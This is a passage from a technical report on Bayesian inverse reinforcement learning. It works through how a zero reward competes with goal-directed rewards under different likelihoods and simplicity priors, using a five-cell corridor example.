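A drawback of counting ties is that a tiny change in the reward can change the likelihood a lot. With the reward of 1 in cells 4 and 5, raising the value in cell 5 to 1.001 makes right the only optimal action there, so the likelihood of the four choices doubles from 1/2 to 1. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) likewise point out that when an agent has two equally good paths to its destination, a tiny change in the reward along one of them rules out half of the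 optimal policies.

A reward of 0.000001 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere is nearly zero, yet it gives the expert's four choices a probability of 1, while a reward of zero everywhere gives them 1/16. The difference arises because we assume the expert never makes a mistake. Such an expert responds to any difference in value, however small, and is indifferent only when the values are exactly equal. If the expert instead makes more mistakes as the differences in value shrink, a tiny reward gives the choices nearly the same probability as zero does.

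If the reward in each cell is drawn at random from a continuous range, a reward of exactly zero everywhere has probability 0, and so does any exact tie. The prior then rules out the zero reward before the observer sees any of the agent's choices. For those choices to be a test of the zero reward, it needs a positive prior probability, as do the other rewards that produce ties.

### When zero ought to win

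An agent may really be indifferent, and a good method should be able to detect this. Suppose the record contains both Left and Right in every cell of the corridor. A faultless expert takes only optimal actions, so both must be optimal everywhere, which happens only if the reward is constant. Every other reward on cells has a likelihood of 0. The zero reward has a tiny likelihood, but it is the only candidate left, so its posterior is 1 whatever its prior was.

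Both actions in any four of the cells would be enough, because each cell supplies one equality in the ring 1–2–4–5–3–1, and any four of these equalities make all five cells' values equal.

If an agent chooses between two actions by tossing a coin at every step, the observer has seen only one action in a cell after one visit. After five visits, the chance that both actions have appeared there is 94%, and after ten it is 99.8%. In the meantime, some rewards will score higher than a reward of zero by luck. For example, if the agent's first choice is Right in cell 3, the reward in cell 5 leads zero by two to one.

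But large leads of this kind are unlikely. If the observer picks a reward R in advance and the sizes of the optimal sets along the way are fixed, the probability that n choices made uniformly at random all fit R is the product of |A*(s_i, R)|/|A|. If they do fit, the Bayes factor is the reciprocal of that product. A reward that would gain ten bits on zero therefore has one chance in 1,024 of doing so by accident. More generally, when zero is true, the average Bayes factor of any other reward against it is exactly 1. The same holds for a collection of rewards weighted by priors that add up to 1, so the chance that the collection leads zero by a factor of K or more is at most 1/K at any given time.

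Ng and Russell's programme, with a low λ, would attribute a goal to 94% of policies chosen by tossing a coin for each cell. An observer with the four equally weighted candidates from the corridor does better, because only three of the 16 possible combinations of choices in cells 2 to 5 fit any candidate apart from zero: Right every time, Left every time, and Right in cells 2 to 4 followed by Left in cell 5. Only zero fits the other 13. This result depends on the list of candidates being short. If the observer added a reward to match each combination, some nonzero reward would always fit, and only a low prior for such rewards could then keep the indifferent agent from looking purposeful.

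The zero reward can also win because every other candidate fails. The pacing agent from the first part of the report goes Left in cells 1, 3 and 5 and Right in cells 2 and 4. If the observer starts it in cells 1, 2 and 4 in turn and watches 20 steps each time, no non-constant reward on cells fits the record, so the zero reward has a posterior probability of 1. Yet it gives this perfectly regular behaviour a probability of only 2^(-60). Bayes' rule compares the candidates with one another, so it can't show that all of them are bad. A likelihood that low is a sign that the list of candidates is missing something, such as a reward that depends on the agent's last move, or the possibility that the agent isn't pursuing a reward at all.

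### Measuring the evidence for a goal

Some researchers use the comparison with a random chooser as a measure in its own right. Xu and Rivera take the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward at random and solving for a near-optimal policy, and divide it by the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random. They treat the random policy as the optimal policy of an agent with zero reward, so when the solver finds exactly optimal policies, the ratio is the Bayes factor for "this agent has some reward from the distribution" over "this agent's reward is zero".

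The claim that an agent has a goal gains very little in the corridor when stated this broadly. If the rewards are random numbers for the five cells, the ratio averages 1 over the 32 policies, because the probabilities add up to 1 under both hypotheses. It is 0 for the pacing policy and its mirror image, so it averages 32/30 for the other 30, or about a tenth of a bit. The ratio can be higher for individual policies that are optimal for an unusually large share of rewards. But the four or five bits against zero in the earlier calculations came from naming a particular reward.

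Adding up the probability of a policy over all rewards is impractical in larger problems, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. In one experiment they generated 10,000 random decision processes with ten states and four actions, solved half of them for an optimal policy and gave the other half random policies. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, the ratio is p/(1 − p). The most informative single feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed did this less often.

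*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better a utility function predicts an agent's decisions than uniform guessing does. In its example, a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, a utility function that values cheese scores one bit per decision, the maximum for two options. If it does so 80% of the time, the score is about 0.28 bits, and if it moves at random, the score is 0.

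MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is also 0 for any utility function that the agent's decisions can't affect. Zero reward is one such function, so it scores 0 even for a mouse that never misses the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese still gets the full bit, because assuming that it wants cheese and reliably does the opposite predicts its movements just as well. Under the likelihood for a faultless expert, the mouse's first step would rule out a desire for cheese.

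### The size principle

Psychologists use the same calculation to explain how people generalise from examples. Suppose a teacher has a set of numbers between 1 and 100 in mind and draws three members at random, with replacement: 20, 70 and 40. The set could be the even numbers or the multiples of ten, since both contain all three. But there are 50 even numbers and only ten multiples of ten, so each example is five times as probable if the teacher means the multiples of ten. After three examples, the factor is 125. This preference for the smaller of two sets that fit grows with every example and is known as the *size principle*. A reward of zero corresponds to the set of all numbers from 1 to 100. No example can contradict that set, but each one lowers its probability relative to any smaller set that fits.

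The size principle depends on how the examples were chosen. Psychologists call it *strong sampling* when the teacher draws them from the set, and *weak sampling* when someone picks a number without regard to the set and then finds out whether it belongs. Under weak sampling, the answer "yes, 20 belongs" is certain for both sets, so it doesn't favour the smaller one. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit, though not consistently.

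Strong sampling is the natural assumption for an expert's actions, because the agent itself selects each action from its optimal set. It isn't the natural assumption for the states, because the observer may have put the agent in cell 2. The likelihood therefore measures how well a reward predicts the agent's action in a cell, but not how well it predicts that the agent would be there.

An observer who can question the expert may get data that rules out a reward of zero. Actions alone can never do this, because they don't show whether the alternatives would have been just as good. Melo and Lopes mention queries of the form "Is action a optimal in state x?" Suppose the observer asks whether Right is optimal in cell 3, and the expert says yes. Both zero and the reward in cell 5 predict that answer with certainty, so it doesn't help the observer choose between them. But if the observer asks about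 Left and the expert truthfully says no, that one answer rules out zero, because under zero every action is optimal.

### Likelihoods that leave out the size of the set

Some inverse reinforcement learning methods drop the size principle, so they don't penalize a reward of zero. When several actions may be optimal in a state, Melo and Lopes switch to a more cautious update that depends only on whether the observed action is in the optimal set. A reward gets a factor of, say, 0.9 if its optimal set contains the action and 0.1 if it doesn't, regardless of how many other actions are in the set.

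This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to find at least one good action in each state. But zero would get a factor of 0.9 at every step, the highest any reward can get. After Right in cells 2 to 5, zero and the reward in cell 5 would both score 0.66. If the agent then took one step Left, zero would score nine times as high as the other reward. Melo and Lopes prove a bound on how quickly the method settles on optimal actions, but the bound guarantees nothing if zero is among the candidates.

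Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, consider it awkward to assume a formula by which rewards produce choices, so they start with the policy instead. They place one prior on policies and another on how close to optimal the expert is. They infer the policy from the record of the expert's choices, then give weight to the rewards under which that policy would lose little value compared with the best one.

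Under zero reward no policy loses anything, so zero would pass at any tolerance and could never rank below another reward. Their experiments exclude zero by using positive rewards that add up to 1 across the states, but a constant reward meets that condition and passes just as easily. Their approach measures how well the agent did under a given reward, whereas the penalty on zero comes from measuring how surprising the agent's choices would have been under that reward.

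### Two meanings of simplicity

Statisticians know the general effect as the Bayesian form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, argues that Bayes' rule favours simple explanations even when we have no preference for them, because a hypothesis that can accommodate many different results has to spread its probability thinly over all of them. This argument does not rely on the aesthetic grounds on which, MacKay notes, people often defend the razor. Many textbooks have copied MacKay's sketch of the effect, and Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, computed a real version for a small data-modelling problem.

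In such a plot, the possible records lie along the horizontal axis, and the height of a curve is the probability that a hypothesis gives to each record. There are 16 possible records for choices in cells 2 to 5 of the corridor. A reward of zero gives a flat line at 1/16, and the reward in cell 5 gives a single spike of height 1. Zero is the most complicated hypothesis when complexity is measured by the range of behaviour a hypothesis allows. It is simple only in that it takes few words to write down, and that kind of simplicity belongs in the prior.

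The razor also applies to vague claims about goals. Suppose the observer says only that the agent wants to be in one particular cell, and considers all five equally likely. Of the five rewards that assign 1 to a single cell, only the one for cell 5 fits the four choices of Right, so the probability of the record under this claim is 1/5 × 1 = 0.2. The factor of 1/5 is an example of what MacKay calls an *Occam factor*, and it arises here because the claim doesn't specify the cell in advance. The record is still 3.2 times as probable under this claim as under a reward of zero, where its probability is 1/16, but it would be 16 times as probable if the claim had specified cell 5.

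In a corridor of 100 cells, the penalty would be larger. If the agent went Right once in each of the last four cells, only a reward in cell 100 would fit, so the claim that the agent has a favourite cell would give the record a probability of 1/100. A reward of zero would give it 1/16 and score higher. After three more pushes against the wall, the probability under zero would fall to 1/128, and the favourite-cell claim, still at 1/100, would score higher.

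## What does the simplicity prior contribute, and how much evidence overturns it?

So far, every candidate reward in the corridor has had the same prior, so only the expert's choices could separate them. A *simplicity prior* gives more initial probability to rewards with shorter descriptions. The zero reward gains the most, and the expert's choices must outweigh this advantage before the observer can conclude that the agent wants something. The prior is also needed because some rewards fit a record of choices perfectly by merely repeating it, and only the length of their descriptions counts against them.

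### The length of a reward in bits

The standard measure of length is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(R), the number of bits in the shortest computer program that prints the reward R and then stops. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. A short loop can print a thousand 9s, but a program that prints a random number has to contain more or less all of its digits.

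The simplicity prior gives R a weight of 2^(-K(R)), so each extra bit in R's shortest program halves the weight. The weight is the probability of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If no program is the beginning of another, a series of coin tosses can produce at most one of them, so the weights add up to at most 1.

For example, a small code for the corridor can use 0 for zero reward and a 1 followed by three more bits for a reward of 1 in a single cell. Three bits have eight values and the corridor has only five cells, so three values are left over. Adding two more bits to each of these gives twelve longer descriptions of six bits each.

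| Reward | Length | How many there are | Total share of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 1 bit | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 in a single cell, such as cell 5 | 4 bits | 5 | 5/16 |
| Others, such as 1 in cells 4 and 5 | 6 bits | 12 | 3/16 |

Few hypotheses can have short descriptions in any code of this kind. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the general limit of at most 2^k hypotheses with descriptions of k bits or fewer.

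A prior of this form also gives a reward of zero a positive probability, which a continuous prior does not. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that no prior can give a positive probability to every number in an interval, because there are uncountably many. But programs can be listed one after another, so a prior can give a positive probability to every reward that has a program. Orseau and colleagues suggest putting this prior on all computable reward functions, which they call "universal IRL", though their experiments use only four goals with equal weights.

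### The break-even point

Suppose a reward R leaves the agent exactly one optimal action in each state where the observer sees it choose. If all n choices fit, R gives them a probability of 1, and zero gives them |A|^(-n), where |A| is again the number of available actions. The posterior odds of R against zero are then

2^(-K(R)) / (2^(-K(0)) × |A|^(-n)) = 2^(n log₂|A| − [K(R) − K(0)])

R overtakes zero when the exponent becomes positive, which happens once

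n > (K(R) − K(0)) / log₂|A|

A reward whose description is 20 bits longer than that of the zero reward reaches the same posterior probability after 20 choices between two actions, 10 choices among four, or 4 choices among 32. Each further choice multiplies its odds over zero by |A|. Choices where R has several equally good best actions supply less evidence, so R needs more choices to overtake zero. The walk along two sides of the 10 × 10 grid supplied 27 bits in 18 moves, which is ample for a reward in the corner, since specifying one cell in a hundred takes only about seven bits.

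The formula assumes that an indifferent agent tosses the coin again each time it returns to a state. If the agent chose one of the 32 policies at the start and kept to it, its behavior in the corridor could never provide more than five bits of evidence against the zero reward. A reward whose description is five or more bits longer could then never become more probable than the zero reward.

We can make the same comparison by adding lengths. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, take the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule, which turns the product of prior and likelihood into a sum. One term is the length of the hypothesis, and the other is the bits needed to describe the data using the hypothesis. The hypothesis with the smallest total is the most probable. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length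 Principle*, calls this way of describing the data a two-part code.

In the corridor, an observer who believes that the agent's reward is zero needs one bit per choice to record whether the agent went Left or Right. An observer who believes that the reward is in cell 5 can work out every choice from the reward and needs no extra bits. The next table compares these two rewards with the reward in cells 4 and 5. It shows each reward's total length and, in brackets, its posterior probability if these three are the only candidates.

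| Choices seen so far | 0 everywhere | 1 in cell 5 | 1 in cells 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit (86%) | 4 bits (11%) | 6 bits (3%) |
| Right in cell 2 | 2 bits (76%) | 4 bits (19%) | 6 bits (5%) |
| Right in cells 2 and 3 | 3 bits (62%) | 4 bits (31%) | 6 bits (8%) |
| Right in cells 2 to 4 | 4 bits (44%) | 4 bits (44%) | 6 bits (11%) |
| Right in cells 2 to 5 | 5 bits (31%) | 4 bits (62%) | 7 bits (8%) |
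| Six more Rights in cell 5 | 11 bits (0.8%) | 4 bits (99%) | 13 bits (0.2%) |

The reward in cell 5 takes three more bits to describe than the zero reward, so the two tie after three choices. After the fourth, the exact posteriors are 4/13 for zero, 8/13 for cell 5 and 1/13 for rewarding both cells 4 and 5. Zero is therefore still half as probable as the leader, compared with 1/16 as probable after four choices with equal priors.

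The reward in cells 4 and 5 never catches up with zero in this record. It starts five bits behind and gains three as the agent walks to cell 5. Both rewards predict the agent's pushes against the wall equally well, so the gap then stays at two bits. To close the gap, the observer would have to put the agent back in cell 2 and watch it walk the corridor again.

The most probable reward isn't always the best basis for a prediction, as Vitányi and Li point out. After four choices, the reward in cell 5 implies that the agent will certainly push Right again. Under the other two rewards, the probability is 1/2. Averaging over all three, the observer should expect another push with a probability of 21/26, or about 81%.

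An indifferent agent will sometimes go Right ten times by luck. No prior can prevent that, but the simplicity prior limits how often such luck misleads the observer. In the full code for the corridor, zero has half of the prior, so all the other rewards together start at even odds with it. If the agent is indifferent, so that its true reward is zero, the chance that the other rewards lead zero by 99 to 1 or more at any given time is at most 1 in 99, by the same limit on lucky leads as before. Adding more candidates doesn't weaken this guarantee, because they all share the other half of the prior.

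### The choice of language

The lengths in the corridor example came from a code made up for that example, and another code would give different lengths. Kolmogorov complexity similarly depends on the choice of programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that the shortest programs for any object differ in length by at most c bits. This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for the first language in the second and then reuse any program from the first.

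Changing the language can therefore change K(R) − K(0) by at most 2c bits, and the break-even point by at most 2c/log₂|A| choices. Observers who use different languages will eventually agree that the agent isn't indifferent if it keeps making informative choices. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that c can be arbitrarily large. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, two observers of the corridor could disagree for up to 2,000 choices.

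Grünwald warns that with short records, the result may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. Suppose the reward in cell 5 took ten bits to describe instead of four. After the ten choices in the table, it would be twice as probable as the zero reward, compared with 128 times as probable under the original code.

An observer could even choose a language that makes a particular object simple. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any object, however complicated, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They argue that such a machine would need the object built into it, and propose accepting only "natural" machines, which have a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. But no reference machine has been agreed on, and they describe choosing one as an outstanding problem in the field.

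Even if there were a natural language for describing rewards, it would not show that simple rewards are more likely to be true. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) defend the preference for simplicity as a practical way to organise a search, but deny that it justifies believing the simpler hypothesis. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that a learner with this preference does no better than guessing when its results are averaged over all the functions it might have to learn. A simplicity prior on rewards therefore assumes that agents' goals tend to be short in the observer's language, which is plausible for a commuter driving to work but less obvious for everything a person cares about.

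Another practical drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it for every object. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints R, a computer would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a program still running will ever stop. Finding a program that prints R gives only an upper limit on K(R). Keinath-Esmail and Louis report a dilemma that the philosopher Neth raised in 2023: practical predictions require a computable approximation, but the defence against language dependence applies only to the uncomputable ideal.

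Grünwald recommends using a language, like the corridor code, that is so limited that the shortest description can always be found. But the observer will then miss some regularities, such as a reward in every third cell of a longer corridor, if the code has no short way to express them.

### Priors that a computer can handle

Ramachandran and Amir use simple formulas for the size and arrangement of the rewards instead of description length. Their first four priors treat the reward r in each state as independent of the others, while the fifth applies to the reward function as a whole. The formulas here omit the constants that make the probabilities add up to 1.

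| Prior | Density | When they suggest using it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The same for all r between −R_max and R_max | The observer knows nothing about the rewards |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most states have negligible rewards |
| Laplace | exp(−\|r\|/2σ) | Most states have negligible rewards |
| Beta | 1/√[(r/R_max)(1 − r/R_max)] | A planning task, with high rewards in a few goal states |
| Ising | exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s') − H Σ R(s)), with the first sum over neighbouring states | Neighbouring states have related rewards |

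The Gaussian and Laplace priors both penalise large rewards, but the Gaussian penalises small ones relatively less. A reward of 1 in one cell and a reward of 0.2 in all five cells have the same total size, so the Laplace prior gives them the same density. The Gaussian prior squares each reward, so its penalty on five rewards of 0.2 is a fifth of its penalty on a single reward of 1. It therefore gives a higher density to the spread-out reward, which is constant and so equivalent to zero.

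Neither prior measures simplicity by length of description. Both prefer a reward of 0.01 in cell 5 to a reward of 1 there, although the two are about equally easy to describe and make the same policy optimal. If the expert never makes mistakes, shrinking the reward in cell 5 raises its prior density without lowering its likelihood, as long as the reward stays above zero. There is therefore no most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir avoid this problem because the expert in their model makes more mistakes when less is at stake.

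The Beta prior puts most of its weight near 0 and near R_max, which suits a task where each state either is a goal or isn't. But the formula is symmetric, so an observer using it expects as many high rewards as low ones. Expressing the belief that goals are rare would require two different exponents.

The Ising prior comes from a model of magnetism in which neighbouring atoms influence each other. When J is negative, it favours similar rewards in neighbouring states. If each cell of the corridor has a reward of either 1 or −1, and H is 0, a constant reward has the highest prior probability because all four pairs of neighbours agree. A reward that singles out cell 5 has three agreeing pairs, and one that singles out cell 3 has two. So this prior also favours rewards that amount to zero before any evidence is considered.

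Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on computer-generated adventure games, in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure while avoiding guards and traps. Many neighbouring states in these games differ only in a detail that no longer matters, such as whether a door is locked after the agent has taken the treasure. The Ising prior recovered rewards closer to the true ones than the uniform and Gaussian priors did. The improvement came from knowledge about dungeons, which a general preference for short programs would not have supplied so directly.

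Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) comes closer to counting descriptions. It allows only rewards that are positive in one state and zero elsewhere, and explains a complicated record by dividing the choices among several such subgoals. Its prior on the divisions is the *Chinese restaurant process*. The first choice gets a subgoal. The i-th choice then joins a subgoal that already has c choices with probability c/(i − 1 + η), and starts a new one with probability η/(i − 1 + η). With η = 1, four choices all share one subgoal with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and have four different subgoals with probability 1/24. This prior is a workable way to favor few subgoals, but the method can't infer that an agent has no goal, because a reward of zero isn't among the candidates.

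### Ng and Russell's method as a most probable reward

Under a Laplace prior, Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward when the observer knows the whole of an optimal policy (Ramachandran and Amir, Theorem 2). The logarithm of that prior is a constant minus Σ|R(s)|/2σ, which has the same form as the programme's penalty, λ Σ|R(s)|. A large λ therefore corresponds to a small σ, which means the observer expects small rewards.

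In the corridor, the programme returned a reward of zero when λ was above 6.88. If we treat the sum of the gaps as the log-likelihood, an observer with this λ expects the reward in a typical cell to have a size of about 0.15. An observer who expected smaller rewards would conclude that the agent was indifferent, even after seeing its entire policy.

Ramachandran and Amir don't include a proof of the theorem, and if the likelihood is a genuine probability, the match can only be approximate. The logarithm of a probability can't rise above 0, whereas the sum of the gaps keeps growing in proportion to the rewards. This matters for a reward of zero, because the case against it depends on the probabilities of all possible behaviours summing to 1 under each reward.

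Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a method that skips this step can fail to rule out a reward of zero. They recast several earlier methods as searches for the most probable reward. For a version of Ng and Russell's method that works from sampled movements, the prior is uniform, and the score that stands in for the likelihood depends on how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return. Under zero there is no shortfall, so zero ties for the highest score. They pair a similar score with a Gaussian prior to represent maximum margin planning without its required margin. Zero then has both the highest score and the highest prior density, so the method selects it whatever the expert does, and no other prior that favours small rewards would change that.

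Choi and Kim also disagree with Ramachandran and Amir about which reward to report. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average reward because the posterior often has several peaks, so the highest one may not be representative. Choi and Kim reply that the average includes many rewards that don't fit the expert's choices. In their example, a chain of five states, the expert always chooses an action that tends to move the agent to the right, and the only other action always returns it to the first state. Even when the prior is centred on the true reward, an agent that maximised the average reward would choose the wrong action in the first state, while the most probable reward reproduces the expert's policy.

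With the same prior and likelihood on a 24 × 24 grid divided into 36 regions, the policy learned from the average reward lost 2.21 in value, and the policy learned from the most probable reward lost 0.16. With 144 regions, the losses were 0.54 and 0.45.

### A reward that copies the behaviour

An observer who is too eager to avoid zero can make the opposite mistake and settle on the behaviour-copying reward. Armstrong and Mindermann, who study observers unsure of the agent's planner as well as its reward, write it as

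R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise

Under this reward, an agent that follows π collects 1 at every step, for a total of 10 if the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that departs from π even once loses 1 and can't make it up later, because no step gives more than 1. So π is the only optimal policy, and the likelihood of any record produced by π is 1. Such a reward exists for every policy, including the pacing policy that no non-constant reward on cells can explain.

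The behaviour-copying reward gives the expert's choices a likelihood of 1, the maximum, so likelihood can't count against it. Statisticians call this problem *overfitting*. In Grünwald's example, some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through all n points on a graph, but it usually predicts new points badly because it has reproduced the random scatter of the original ones. In the two-part code, a reward of zero needs almost no description but leaves every choice to be recorded separately. The copying reward is at the opposite extreme, with nothing left to record because its description already contains all the choices.

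The simplicity prior prevents a reward that copies the record from having an advantage over zero when behaviour is random. The choices in cells 2 to 5 can produce sixteen records, so copying them all takes sixteen rewards. Zero has half of the prior, and if the sixteen share the other half equally, each has a weight of 1/32 and a length of five bits. Zero also takes five bits, one for its description and four for the choices. The copying reward therefore ties with zero at best, and if some of the sixteen have shorter descriptions, others must have longer ones. The same holds for records of any length.

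If the behaviour has a pattern, a reward that copies it can be short enough to be preferred to a reward of zero. The prior then favours the true reward only if that reward has a shorter description than the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. They also discuss a thermostat, which is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting".

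However, a policy can sometimes be described more briefly than by listing its actions, as "whatever is best under reward R" followed by a program for working out what is best. The copying reward then needs only R, this planning program and a line that turns the resulting policy into a reward. Orseau and colleagues make the corresponding point about describing an agent as a mechanism, which adds at most the length of an interpreter. The true reward's advantage over the copy is therefore limited, however large the world is and however long the record. It can still be decisive, since if planning takes 100 bits to describe, the odds are 2^100 to 1 in favor of the true reward. The *speed prior*, which also penalizes computing time, can widen the gap, because the description of the copy includes all the planning.

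The prior helps much less in the corridor. The reward that copies always going Right gives 1 for pressing Right in any cell, so it means "likes pressing Right". If the code gives it one of the spare six-bit descriptions, its description is two bits longer than that of the reward in cell 5. Both rewards predict every choice in the record with certainty, so the reward in cell 5 stays four times as probable however long the observer watches. After the ten choices in the table, adding "likes pressing Right" to the candidates gives it a posterior of 20% and lowers that of the reward in cell 5 from 99% to 79%. Zero is still below 1%. The observer can be confident that the agent wants something, but favours the reward in cell 5 over "likes pressing Right" only because the code gives it a shorter description. If both had four-bit descriptions, they would stay equally probable.

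Ramachandran and Amir let rewards depend only on states, partly to avoid overfitting, which excludes the explanation that the agent likes pressing Right. But this restriction doesn't prevent overfitting in general. In the corridor, for 30 of the 32 policies, some reward on cells makes that policy the only optimal one, so an observer with enough freedom to adjust the five cells' rewards can still find a reward to fit almost any behaviour. The restriction also excludes the correct explanation if the agent really does like pressing Right.

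Changing the layout can distinguish the two rewards. If the observer adds cells 6 and 7 to the right end of the corridor and puts the agent in cell 6, an agent that wants to be in cell 5 will go Left, and one that likes pressing Right will go Right. Each of these choices has probability 0 under the other reward, so a single step eliminates one of the rewards, which no number of pushes against the old wall could do.

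## What changes when the expert makes mistakes?

If the likelihood assumes a faultless expert, a single mistake permanently rules out the true reward. Real experts make mistakes, so the observer needs a likelihood that allows for them. Under such a likelihood, the zero reward still becomes less probable relative to the true reward, but more slowly, and it can now become more probable than a wrong reward that the observer holds with too much confidence.

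### An expert who errs at a fixed rate

Suppose the expert takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. If each state has four actions and only one is best, each of the other three has probability ε/3. Melo and Lopes use a likelihood of this kind, with one probability for each optimal action in a state and another for each suboptimal one. Under a reward of zero, every action is optimal, so each still has probability 1/4.

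An action with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record. With ε = 0.1, the average cost per choice under the true reward is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(3/0.1) = 0.14 + 0.49 = 0.63 bits

Each choice takes 2 bits to encode under the zero reward, 1.37 bits more than under the true reward. The last column of the table shows how many choices it takes, on average, for a true reward to make up for a description 20 bits longer than the zero reward's.

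| Error rate ε | Cost under the true reward | Gain over zero | Choices needed to make up 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 bits | 1.37 bits | 15 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 bits | 0.79 bits | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 bits | 0.21 bits | 96 |
| 0.75 | 2 bits | 0 bits | Never |

At ε = 0.75, the expert takes each of the four actions a quarter of the time, as an indifferent agent would, so we cannot distinguish the two however many choices we observe.

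These figures assume that the reward is the true one and that the observer knows ε. A wrong reward can do much worse. With ε set to 0.1, each correct prediction gains 1.85 bits over the zero reward and each incorrect one loses 2.91 bits, so a reward has to predict the expert's action 61% of the time to match the zero reward. A reward that is right half the time is right twice as often as chance, but it still loses 0.53 bits per choice. If the observer had set ε to 0.5, the same reward would have gained 0.21 bits per choice.

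When the expert was faultless, the agent's first step Right in the corridor ruled out a reward in cell 1. With ε = 0.1, that reward remains possible, but after four steps Right its likelihood is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, which is 1/625 of the likelihood of a zero reward.

### When mistakes depend on what is at stake

If the expert makes mistakes at a fixed rate, regardless of how much reward each mistake loses, a tiny reward in cell 5 explains the expert's choices as well as a large one does, and both still explain them better than a reward of zero.

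Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider only how much return each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, and don't assign probabilities to actions. They cap this loss and keep every reward under which it stays below the cap. As in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's method, a constant reward always meets this condition, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to avoid such rewards.

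Ramachandran and Amir make the probability of an action depend on its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b))

Here Q*(s, a) is the Q-value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses the observer's confidence in the expert. This rule is called the *Boltzmann likelihood*, after a physics formula of the same form. It describes an expert who may make a mistake now but judges each action as if no more mistakes will follow. As α grows, the rule approaches the one for an expert who never makes mistakes, including the even split between equally good actions.

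If the reward is zero, every Q-value is 0 and every exponential is 1, so each action has probability 1/|A| whatever α is. The earlier guarantee still holds. If a reward gives every observed action the highest Q-value in its state, each of those actions has a probability of at least 1/|A|, so that reward scores at least as high as the zero reward.

The next table shows the formula's results for the agent that goes Right in cells 2, 3, 4 and 5, with rewards of different sizes in cell 5.

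| α × reward in cell 5 | Probability of Right in cell 4 | Likelihood of the four choices | Lead over zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.504 | 0.064 | 0.04 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.543 | 0.082 | 0.38 bits |
| 1 | 0.847 | 0.396 | 2.67 bits |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.00 bits |

A tiny reward now gains almost nothing on zero, so the sudden jump in likelihood that came with a faultless expert is gone.

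A slip also counts less against a reward when less is at stake. With α = 1 and a reward of 1 in cell 5, a step Left from cell 4 reduces the reward's lead by 1.7 bits, while a step Left from cell 5, where the agent can return at once, reduces it by 0.8 bits. With α = 10, that step from cell 5 reduces it by 12 bits. If an agent made the four Rights and then slipped once, the true reward would be 8 bits behind a reward of zero, because an observer with α = 10 is sure that such an agent doesn't slip.

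Choices that look like mistakes may have reasons that the observer can't see. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that economists reach a formula of the same shape without assuming any mistakes. In their models, each action also has a temporary benefit or drawback hidden from the observer, and the agent always chooses the best action after taking these into account. For example, a commuter might take the slower road one morning to stop at a bakery. On this reading, a reward of zero means that the agent cares about nothing in the observer's model, though it may care about other things.

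Both models treat mistakes as random. Kim and colleagues object that likelihood methods tend to assign more reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it isn't optimal. This objection matters when experts keep making the same mistake.

### A small reward or an unreliable expert?

The predicted probabilities depend only on the product of α and R, because multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies all its Q-values by the same number. A reward of 1 with α = 1 gives the same probabilities as a reward of 0.01 with α = 100. Shrinking either α or R makes the probabilities of the actions more equal, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an erratic agent cares little about the outcome or is bad at choosing.

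If the observer fixes α, the size of the reward becomes meaningful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a given α, the full set of action probabilities determines how far each action's Q-value falls below the best one, and these gaps in turn determine the probabilities. If α = 1 and an agent goes Right 71% of the time in cell 5, its Q-value there must be 0.9 higher for Right than for Left. If the agent never made mistakes, the observer could infer only that Right was better.

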